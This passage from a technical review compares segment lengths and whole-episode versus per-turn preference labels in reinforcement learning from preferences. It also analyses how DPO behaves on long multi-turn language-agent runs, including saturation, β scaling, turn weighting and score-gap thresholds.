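| 50 | 4.5 | 12.2 | 16.7 |
| 224 | 9.6 | 2.1 | 11.7 |
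| 500 | 14.3 | 0.1 | 14.4 |

The bound is lowest at a length of 224 steps. With four times as many steps to watch, the first term halves and the best length rises to 309 steps.

These numbers probably overstate the best length, because the bound leaves out two problems with long segments. First, it assumes the scores are known, but the learner has only votes, which saturate when the gap is large. Second, it doesn't account for how SP3O reuses old segments. For each action, the update divides the probability under the new policy by the probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios together. If every ratio is 1.01, the product is 1.05 over 5 steps, 1.6 over 50 and 145 over 500, so a few long segments can dominate the update. SP3O limits each ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, but this doesn't prevent the problem because 1.01 is already within that range.

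### What happened as episodes got longer

Assmus and colleagues tested segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps on three simulated robots, with 100 runs per setting. They compared SP3O with three methods that use whole episodes: online DPO, which applies direct preference optimization to fresh pairs; P3O, which SP3O extends; and Zhang and Ying's algorithm, which shifts the policy in random directions. The table shows how the final reward per step changed as the episodes got longer.

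| Robot | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | Zhang and Ying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | rose | rose | flat | fell |
| HalfCheetah | flat | fell | flat | fell |
| Swimmer | rose | fell | fell | fell |

On every robot, at least one of SP3O's three segment lengths beat every other method at the longest horizon. Picking the best of three lengths afterwards somewhat overstates SP3O's advantage. Methods trained on whole-episode labels didn't always do worse as episodes got longer, since Online DPO improved on Ant and P3O held steady on two robots. The researchers left out robots that often end an episode early by falling, so the pattern may not hold for them.

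Saturation can't explain why the whole-episode methods fell behind. For those methods, the researchers multiplied the gap in return by 10/H, where H is the episode length. Two policies whose average rewards differ by 0.05 per step therefore had an average scaled gap of 0.5 at any length, which gives the better one 62 percent of the votes.

Online DPO and P3O always used 45 pairs of whole episodes per update. SP3O used enough segment pairs to match their total number of steps, so with 1,000-step episodes it had 900 pairs of 50-step segments or 9,000 pairs of 5-step segments. At 50 votes per pair, that is 2,250 answers per update for whole episodes and 450,000 for 5-step segments. Assmus and colleagues matched the methods by steps because they reasoned that this gives the judge equal amounts of information, but the judge gives up to 200 times as many answers with SP3O. They acknowledge that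 SP3O suits only settings where feedback is easy to get.

The simulated judge also had an advantage over a person, because the program used the discounted reward that the robot later collected in the episode as Q̂. If the reward is steady, γ is 0.99 and the end of the episode is far off, steps after the segment contribute about 95 percent of a 5-step segment's score and about 60 percent of a 50-step segment's score. A person watching five steps would have to guess nearly all of the score, so the experiment tests short segments only for a judge who can predict later rewards well.

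A further experiment on HalfCheetah varied segment length from 5 to 40 steps and averaged the results over 4,000 runs. Episodes were 1,000 steps long, and the six labelling budgets ranged from one-sixteenth of the original to twice the original. The best segment length rose steadily with the budget, as the bound predicts. A team with few labels should therefore use shorter segments than a team with many, if both measure their budget in steps.

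### Sentences instead of whole texts

Assmus and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 6 billion parameters to produce less toxic text. At each training step, the model wrote two continuations for each of eight prompts. Online DPO and P3O compared whole continuations, while SP3O compared randomly paired single sentences. A separate toxicity classifier labeled the pairs, and a pair counted only if its two scores differed by at least 0.05.

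With continuations of up to 64 tokens, SP3O did about as well as P3O, and both did better than Online DPO. With 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O lowered toxicity faster than before, while the other two slowed down. The cause may again be the number of labels, because longer continuations contain more sentences but still form only eight whole pairs. The gain was in speed, since for a given distance from the original model, each method reached about the same toxicity at every length.

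This test is more realistic than the robot one because the labeler judged each sentence alone, without seeing what came after it. But toxicity is easy to detect in a single sentence. A flaw that only appears across sentences, such as a contradiction, would not show up in these labels.

### Evidence for longer comparisons

Knox and colleagues found that longer segments helped. They varied the length from 1 to 20 steps in 30 small gridworlds, used between 3 and 3,000 labeled pairs, and counted the grids where the learned reward led to a near-optimal policy. For each number of pairs, they calculated the rank correlation between segment length and success, which is 1 if every increase in length helps and 0 if length makes no difference.

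| Labels | Average correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward, noiseless | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Summed reward, sampled | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Regret, noiseless | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| Regret, sampled | 0.47 | 0.016 |

The test used only seven dataset sizes, and 0.016 is the lowest p-value possible with seven values. The correlation measures the effect's consistency, not its size. From their charts, Knox and colleagues judge the effect to be large for noiseless sums, smaller for sampled sums and minor for sampled regret.

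They suspect that longer segments make credit assignment harder but cover more events and more combinations of events. Regret labels had less to gain from longer segments, probably because they already reflect what happens after the segment. When the labels were noiseless, regret did clearly better on most short segments, but the two kinds of label did about equally well at 20 steps.

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit from long segments, though at a different stage of learning. The method learns an advantage for every step from labels on segments, adds up the advantages over a segment, and uses the total to set how strongly the policy imitates that segment. Every action in the segment gets the same weight. In one test, the researchers trained the advantage model once, on 500 labels for 64-step segments, and then varied only the length of the segments in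 the policy update. The figures are averages over ten simulated robot-arm tasks.

| Steps per segment in the policy update | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 78.2% |
| 32 | 75.8% |
| 16 | 69.9% |
| 8 | 64.3% |

This result arises because one label affects every step equally. The labels constrain only the total for a segment, so a sum over 64 steps is more trustworthy than a sum over 8, which may contain an arbitrary share of the credit. The result is not evidence that people should compare longer clips, because the labels were the same in every row.

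The data also suited long segments. They came from four policies of different skill, so good actions tended to occur together, as did bad ones. Taranovic and colleagues expect weights for single actions would do better if quality varied at random from step to step, and they list segments that mix good and bad actions as a weakness of their method.

Another test varied the length of the labeled segments. The total number of steps stayed roughly equal, with 10,000 pairs of 64-step segments and 20,000 pairs of 32-step segments. When the policy update used whole segments, performance stayed fairly stable across lengths. When it used the advantages of single steps, performance fell sharply as segments grew from 1 step to about 16, then stayed low. How much longer segments lower performance therefore depends on whether the policy update requires a score for each step. These labels ranked segments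 by how probable their actions were under an expert policy, which is closer to regret than to return, so labels based on summed rewards might give a different pattern.

### Equal numbers of pairs or equal numbers of steps

Knox and colleagues used the same number of pairs for every segment length, so longer segments gave the learner more steps. With 3,000 pairs, it saw 120,000 steps when segments had 20 steps and only 6,000 when they had one. Assmus and colleagues fixed the total number of steps, so shorter segments brought more labels. Because of this difference, better results with long segments in the first study don't contradict better results with short segments in the second.

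For the two walking robots, the best length of 48 steps calculated earlier assumes a fixed number of labels. If the number of steps is fixed instead, we should maximise the information per step. The scaled gap x must then satisfy x·tanh(x/2) = 1 rather than 2, which gives x ≈ 1.54 and a length of 31 steps. If A led by only 0.005 per step, the best length would be 480 steps with a fixed number of labels and 309 with a fixed number of steps. In this example, the best length depends much more on the size of the lead than on the type of budget.

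In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide an episode of H steps into m equal segments, and the agent gets feedback at the end of each. With m = H this can be ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward at every step, and with m = 1 the agent gets feedback only once, on the whole episode. The feedback is either the sum of the segment's noisy rewards or a yes-or-no answer, where the probability of a yes is the logistic function of the segment's total reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends this setting to large problems whose rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features.

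Cutting an episode into segments makes yes-or-no verdicts more informative about the size of the reward, but it doesn't make estimates from reward sums more precise. Suppose every step earns 0.05. A verdict on all 500 steps would be a no only once in 72 billion cases. Ten segments of 50 steps give ten verdicts, each with a 7.6 percent chance of being a no, so the proportion of noes can be used to estimate the reward per step. Sums don't saturate as verdicts do, so a single total is enough to estimate the average reward. If the noise at each step has a standard deviation of 1, the total over 500 steps gives a standard error of 0.045, the same as ten sums over 50 steps combined. The ten sums only add information about which part of the episode earned the reward.

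### The cost of a person's time

When people label the clips, the main constraint is their time rather than the number of pairs or steps. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame, which matches the pattern in the later experiments. People needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips the time they took grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers therefore aimed for the shortest clips for which this proportionality held. In Atari games, people also often found longer clips easier to compare, because single frames give little context.

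If each comparison takes a fixed amount of time on top of watching the clips, the best clip length moves towards the best length for a fixed number of labels. For example, if understanding a pair takes as long as watching 30 steps of both clips, the best length for the walking robots is 39 steps, between 31 and 48.

Judges can save time by making several comparisons after reading or watching something once. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), people needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Making three comparisons per passage cut the average time per comparison from 4 minutes to about 2.3. Someone who has watched a 500-step episode could likewise compare it with several others, as long as they still remember it.

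Counting answers instead of labeling time can also give the wrong ranking of methods. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares preferences with sparser labels that take people less time per query, and plots the results against measured minutes of feedback. After 20 minutes, every preference method did considerably better than the method using the sparser labels. The experiments on segment length above used simulated labelers, so they have no measurements of human labeling time.

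### The case for whole episodes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose whole episodes for Preference-Based Reward Repair, their method for correcting a faulty reward function. They want simulated labels to follow regret, as human choices tend to, but regret takes too much computation in most of their tasks. In deterministic tasks, regret and return give the same preference between whole episodes with the same start and end states, so with whole episodes the program can add up rewards instead of computing regret.

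They accept that credit assignment becomes harder and suspect that this caused some of the noise in their results. They also concede that nobody knows whether people judge full episodes by regret. Extending the delivery study's findings from three moves to 300 steps is a considerable stretch.

| Task | Episode length | Length compared | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 361 |
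| Pandemic lockdowns | 192 | 192 | 6,241 |
| Highway traffic | 300 | 300 | 361 |
| Insulin doses | 5,760 | 1,920 | 1,521 |

The researchers made an exception to their own rule for the insulin task, cutting each episode into three segments because whole episodes took too much memory. The second and third segments start in whatever state the patient has reached, so they don't meet the condition that let return substitute for regret. The labels also discount rewards at 0.99 per step, so the first 458 steps of a 1,920-step segment hold 99 percent of the weight. The remaining three-quarters hardly affect the label unless a late reward is very large.

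In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward function and compares that policy's episodes with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. It matched or beat all five alternatives, including methods that learn a reward from scratch, on every task, and its final policies outperformed the reference policies. After two rounds it was well ahead on every task except traffic, where it tied with one alternative. With nine runs per method, it beat each alternative significantly in at least one round on three tasks, but not on traffic.

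One of the alternatives, which learned a reward for the tomato task from scratch, shows how whole-episode labels can mislead a learner. After 1,800 labels, including many where the preferred episode had more visits to tomatoes, it rewarded every step on a tomato square, although the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The trained agent therefore stayed on a single tomato square instead of watering the rest.

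The task is easier for Reward Repair because its starting reward is mostly right and the labels only have to reveal a few faulty rewards. A nearly certain label is enough for this, since it still shows that an episode spent at the sprinkler is worse. When the researchers replaced the starting reward with a random neural network, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance on the tomato task. They didn't repeat the experiments with shorter segments, so we can't tell whether using whole episodes helped or the method succeeded despite it.

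Theory gives some reason to think preferences can work for long tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) introduces Markov decision contests, in which pairwise preferences replace rewards. Preferences are more general than rewards because they can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The paper proves that an optimal policy still needs to depend only on the current state, and that one can be found exactly in polynomial time, as with ordinary rewards. A simple algorithm called Hedged Policy Iteration approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√K over K iterations, so halving the remaining error takes about four times as many iterations. On 13 complex tasks with long horizons, the algorithm and a variant learned significantly more efficiently than SPPO, the closest earlier algorithm.

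### Judging episodes and training on snippets

A reward model can train on shorter segments than the episodes a judge ranks. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns from ranked demonstrations a reward that gives higher-ranked ones a larger total. An agent trained on that reward can outperform the best demonstration. T-REX trains the reward on short snippets cut from the demonstrations and gives each snippet the rank of its episode. A judge who ranks two 500-step episodes therefore labels 100 pairs of 50-step snippets, because each of the ten snippets from one episode can be paired with each of the ten from the other.

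These hundred labels all repeat one judgment, so they contain much less information than a hundred separate answers. Many would also be wrong for the snippets themselves. For the two walking robots with independent noise at every step, the snippet from the losing episode has the higher partial return in about 37 percent of pairs.

The inherited labels are better evidence about the policies, though, because they favour policy A 79 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for labels based on the snippets' own partial returns. The method therefore suits differences that last the whole episode, such as a steadier walk. But if the losing robot walked as well as the winner until it fell at step 400, eight of its ten snippets show good walking, and T-REX labels all eight as worse.

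## Preference pairs from task scores for language-model agents

A language model can act as an agent by working in turns. In each turn, which counts as one step, it writes text that ends in an action, such as a search query or a command, and then receives the result from the environment. A complete episode is called a run below. Many agent tasks give a single reward at the end, so a run's return is its final score, and a segment cut from the middle has a partial return of zero. Researchers usually get preference labels from such scores by comparing finished runs.

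Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, published an early method of this kind, exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). They tested it in a simulated online shop, in text-based science experiments and on simulated household tasks, where expert runs averaged 4.9, 14.4 and 10.1 turns. It works as follows:

1. Train the model to imitate expert runs.
2. Let it attempt every training task once.
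3. Compare each attempt's final score with the expert's score on the same task and prefer the higher. Discard the pair if the scores are equal.
4. Train on the pairs, then repeat from step 2 with the improved agent.

Later researchers often run the agent several times on each task and pair those runs with each other. Both runs in a pair come from the same task, so neither is preferred because its task was easier.

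ETO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average shopping score from 63.1 after imitation alone to 67.4, and its score on unfamiliar science tasks from 53.0 to 65.0. Scores stopped improving after one or two rounds and then fell. Song and colleagues blame overfitting, because every round used the same expert runs.

### What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

Suppose a coding agent tries to fix the same bug three times. In run A, it fixes the bug in 12 turns. In run B, it breaks an unrelated file, repairs it and fixes the bug after 45 turns. In run C, it works carefully for 15 turns but overlooks a rare case and fails one of 20 tests. A pass-or-fail score gives A and B a 1 and C a 0. A and B tie, so they form no pair, but B is preferred to C. Training on that preference makes B's detours more likely and C's sound work less likely. Scoring by the share of tests passed would raise C's score to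 0.95 without changing the labels.

A pass-or-fail score also determines which tasks contribute pairs. If the agent attempts each task four times, a task yields a pair only if at least one attempt passes and one fails. That happens for 88 percent of tasks where the agent succeeds half the time, but only 34 percent where it succeeds nine times in ten and 19 percent where it succeeds one time in twenty.

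Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, prefer any run that passes the unit tests to any run that fails. They show that the usual training objective preserves the starting model's relative probabilities for two equally successful runs, so if one was nine times as likely as the other, it remains nine times as likely. Their method adds a bonus for varied behaviour. If the bonus has the same weight as the penalty for leaving the starting model, the ratio falls to three to one. The added variety helps when the agent makes many attempts and a program picks the best, but it doesn't indicate which solution is better.

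Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, break ties by efficiency. They run the agent four times on a question, have another language model judge the answers, and score each run as

score = correctness − 0.05·(tool calls / most in the group) − 0.05·(turns / most in the group)

The highest-scoring of the four runs becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring the loser. The penalties total at most 0.1, so a correct run always beats an incorrect one, and a quick success beats a slow one. But the quicker run may not be the more careful one, and if all four runs fail, the one in which the agent gave up soonest scores highest.

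### How DPO learns from a pair

Most of these methods train on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. It adjusts the policy π directly, without a reward model, and compares it with a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref. The derivation has five steps:

1. Take as the goal the highest expected score R, minus λ times the KL divergence between π and π_ref.
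2. The policy that achieves this goal gives a run τ the probability π_ref(τ)·exp(R(τ)/λ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities of all possible runs on the task add up to 1.
3. Solve for the score: R(τ) = λ·log[π(τ)/π_ref(τ)] + λ·log Z.
4. Subtract the loser's score from the winner's. Both runs have the same task and so the same Z, which cancels.
5. Put the difference into the Bradley–Terry model and take the negative logarithm of the winner's probability.

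The result is

loss = −log σ(β_DPO·Δ)

where σ is the logistic function and Δ is the sum of log[π(action)/π_ref(action)] over the winner's turns minus the same sum over the loser's turns. The sums arise because a run's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The environment's replies are equally likely under both policies, so they drop out.

This derivation is exact over many turns only in a deterministic environment, so the loss is an approximation if a search engine or a conversation partner can reply differently to the same message.

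### How the sum grows with the run

The walking robots' returns grew with episode length, so the preference labels based on them were nearly certain. Task scores stay between 0 and 1, so the gap between two scores doesn't grow with length, but Δ still does because every turn adds a term to it.

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of each of the winner's turns by 0.05 and lowered that of each of the loser's turns by 0.05, which changes each turn's probability by about 5 percent. The table uses β_DPO = 0.1, as Song and colleagues did for the shopping and science tasks. The last column shows the pair's gradient on each turn's log-probability as a fraction of its value at the start of training.

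| Turns in each run | Δ | Predicted chance that the winner wins | Remaining push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 52.5% | 95% |
| 50 | 5 | 62.2% | 76% |
| 500 | 50 | 99.3% | 1.3% |

If a turn contains 50 tokens, training on the 500-turn pair nearly stops once the probability of each token has changed by a tenth of a percent. To reach the same 99.3 percent on a 10-turn pair, training would have to make each of the winner's turns 12 times as likely and each of the loser's turns one-twelfth as likely. Training on a long pair therefore changes the probability of a decisive turn very little, and a single label doesn't show which turn was decisive.

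Runs of unequal length cause another problem. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) describes two runs by the same agent on one household task, a success after 14 turns and a failure after 50. With changes of 0.05 per turn, the failure would contribute 78 percent of Δ, and DPO could then fit the label mainly by making the failure's turns less likely. The paper is about reinforcement learning methods that treat each turn as a separate training example, where the longer run also counts for more. If every turn is given its run's outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average over turns is 0.22, while the average over the two runs is 0.5.

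### DPO's β is not the labeler's β

The labeler's β sets how reliably the higher score wins. β_DPO mixes this with something else, as Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, explains. In the derivation above,

β_DPO = λ·β

so it combines the penalty for leaving the starting model with the labeler's consistency, and the labels alone can't separate the two. When pairs always go to the higher score, the labeler's β is infinite and the formula gives no usable value. β_DPO is then simply a setting to tune. Truong and colleagues used 0.001, while Song and colleagues used 0.5 for the household tasks.

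β_DPO also affects the speed of training. The loss pushes Δ up with strength β_DPO·(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the label. Training starts with π equal to π_ref and p at 0.5, so halving β_DPO halves the first update. Researchers often expect a smaller β_DPO to let the policy move further from the starting model, but Kruzhilov found that this holds only up to a point. With a fixed learning rate and a 4-billion-parameter model, the final KL divergence per token was 0.54 at β_DPO = 0.01 and 0.83 at 0.002, but the policy hardly moved when β_DPO was very small.

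Models can differ in these ways and still have similar losses, because the loss depends only on the product β_DPO·Δ. In another of Kruzhilov's experiments, models trained with β_DPO at 0.01 and 0.02, with learning rates chosen to compensate, had almost identical validation losses. Yet their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on an instruction-following test differed by about 14 percentage points.

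Dividing the loss by β_DPO leaves its minimum unchanged and makes the push 1 − p, so β_DPO no longer directly changes the training speed. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that this trains better models, since retuning the learning rate can have much the same effect. All the experiments used ordinary preference data, but the distinction between saturation and training speed should matter for long agent runs too. To make 500-turn pairs saturate no sooner than 50-turn pairs, one might lower β_DPO from 0.1 to 0.01. That also cuts the first push on a decisive turn from 0.05 to 0.005. With the divided loss, the first push is 0.5 at either value of β_DPO.

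### Giving later turns less weight

For single answers, the usual remedy for length effects is to divide each sum by the answer's length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO training is sensitive to answer length. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) explains that the undivided sum tends to grow with length, which often leads DPO to favour longer, worse answers.

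Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, adapted the idea to agents. Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, instead of changes in its choices alone. This makes the normalising constant Z the same at every turn. The constants still don't cancel if one run has more turns, so DMPO also normalises for length. The result is the DPO loss with a weight on each turn:

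weight = γ^t·(1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

where T is the number of turns and t counts from 0. The first turn always has a weight of 1, and later turns count for less.

These weights don't add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, their sum is 4.6 over 10 turns, 9.7 over 50 and 10 over 500, so Δ stops growing, but the first 20 of 500 turns hold 88 percent of the weight. With γ = 0.99, the sum rises from 23 over 50 turns to 97 over 500, so much of the growth returns. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) also object to the derivation, saying it applies the discount twice and normalises for length without a rigorous proof.

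DMPO's measured advantage is small. When the losing runs included repeated actions and meaningless text, it beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. With cleaner losing runs, it scored 0.724 on familiar science tasks against ETO's 0.685, and the two scored nearly the same on shopping. The difference was clearest when Shi and colleagues sorted noisy losing runs by length into three groups with the same number of pairs. DPO's performance fell quickly as the losing runs got longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly stable.

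### Whole runs, single turns and stretches in between

Researchers can compare shorter parts of a long run instead of reweighting it. Song and colleagues tried this in 2024 by following the expert up to some turn, letting the agent choose the next action, and judging that action by the final score. With the same settings as for whole runs, the shopping score fell to 8.3. Gentler settings raised it to 62.8, slightly below the score from imitation alone. Song and colleagues suspect that the final score measures a single action too inaccurately.

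Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, compared whole-run pairs with a later step-level method that estimates each action's value from repeated continuations. On shopping, household and database tasks, the two averaged 63.5 and 63.8, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Better estimates had brought the step-level method up to this level, but creating its data for the household tasks took about 750,000 calls to a language model, compared with 30,000 for whole runs. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) adds that step-level training can produce too many pairs, and that treating every expert action as correct doesn't work if the expert often fails.

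Gao and colleagues got better results by adding pairs of action groups, such as the few actions needed to take an apple from a fridge. Their method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (unrelated to Hindsight Preference Learning), samples an alternative group of equal length from the same point and scores both groups by the average result of five continuations. Combining pairs of whole runs, steps and groups raised the average score to 67.3. Arbitrary groups of three actions gave 66.3, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding meaningful sub-tasks.

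Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated negotiations and other social conversations. GPT-4o identified a mistaken turn in a poor conversation, the agent continued from there five times, and GPT-4o picked the stretch of the best continuation that accounted for its better result. The loss compared this stretch with an equally long one from the original conversation. Starting from a shared history also limits how much the other speaker's behaviour can affect the comparison. In work on models that play characters, *DynSess* (2026) likewise compares stretches of several turns that continue the same conversation.

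The table collects the results. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Single turns or steps | Whole runs | Stretches or mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, 2024 | 62.8 | 67.4 | 64.3 |
| Social conversations, 2025 | 5.34 | 5.45 | 5.63 |
| Shopping, household and database tasks, 2025 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 67.3 |
| General assistant questions, 2026 | not tested | 21.3 | 36.2 |

The last row comes from Truong and colleagues, who trained on whole runs and on pairs of similar turns from winning and losing runs. Like RoDiF, the method assumes that the winning run had the better action at every matched turn, but it improved results on all four tests in that comparison. On a set of competition mathematics problems, for example, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 43.3 percent.

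They then reduced the weight of pairs that the policy already predicts well, which raised the score on the assistant questions to 41.7. At their setting, a pair predicted with 90 percent confidence produces a gradient about 34 times smaller than under the ordinary loss. A stronger reduction lowered the scores. With long runs, the policy reaches high confidence after tiny changes per turn, so this weighting could make whole-run pairs saturate even sooner.

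These runs were short. Gao and colleagues capped them at 30 turns for household tasks and 10 for the others. Truong and colleagues allowed 3 turns in training and 10 in testing. Shorter units also did better in SP3O's experiment with longer texts, but neither that experiment nor these studies show how DPO performs over 50 or 500 turns.

### A β sweep over 11 steps

Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026) varied β_DPO on a multi-step task in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*. Their agent reads sections of insurance rules until it has enough evidence to decide whether to approve a medical procedure. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each section read subtracts 0.1. The researchers paired runs by return, then compared the actions of the higher-return and lower-return runs at each step.

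| β_DPO | Training epochs | Correct decisions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 79.5% | 11.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 85.5% | 11.2 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 92.0% | 10.6 |

Sharifullin and colleagues credit the higher β_DPO, which they say kept the policy close to a well-trained starting point. But the runs with a higher β_DPO also trained for longer. And according to Kruzhilov's analysis, a higher β_DPO also makes the updates larger, although the optimizer they used partly hides that effect. We can't separate these explanations using the table.

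Eleven steps are about a fifth of 50 and one forty-fifth of 500. More importantly, each comparison used one action from each run, so Δ contained no sum that could grow with run length, and the sweep would provide little evidence about saturation even if the runs were much longer. The policy was also a small network choosing among 11 actions, not a language model. The researchers had rejected whole-run pairs because their training runs lasted only three to eight steps, and a policy trained on whole runs couldn't generalize to the longer test runs.

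### Requiring a minimum score gap

ETO accepts any difference in score, so a shopping run that scores 0.81 is preferred to one that scores 0.80 just as strongly as to one that scores 0. Some researchers set stricter conditions. Ma and colleagues used a conversation as the losing example only if it scored below 7 out of 10 for reaching its goal, and kept the pair only if a new continuation scored higher on the goal or the relationship between the speakers. Gao and colleagues kept expert shopping runs only if they scored above 0.8. Neither group compared its cutoff with training without one.

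A minimum gap is most useful when the scores are noisy. Suppose an expert's action group and another group each lead to success half the time, and researchers score each group with five continuations, as in Hierarchical Preference Learning. By chance alone, the expert's group will score higher by at least 0.2 in 38 percent of cases, by at least 0.4 in 17 percent and by at least 0.8 in 1 percent.

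Gao and colleagues kept all the pairs, grouped them by gap with boundaries at 0.7 and 0.4, and began training with large gaps. Compared with using all pairs from the start, this raised the average from 65.3 to 66.9 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 57.6 to 58.3 for a smaller one. Ordering by length as well raised the averages to 67.8 and 58.7. These modest gains support starting with clear cases rather than removing close ones.

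Keeping only pairs with large score gaps could do harm. When Shi and colleagues removed losing runs full of repeated actions and meaningless text, DMPO's scores rose by about 5 percent on shopping tasks and 11 percent on science tasks. Such runs will often score far below the expert, so requiring a minimum gap would tend to keep them and discard a careful near miss like run C.
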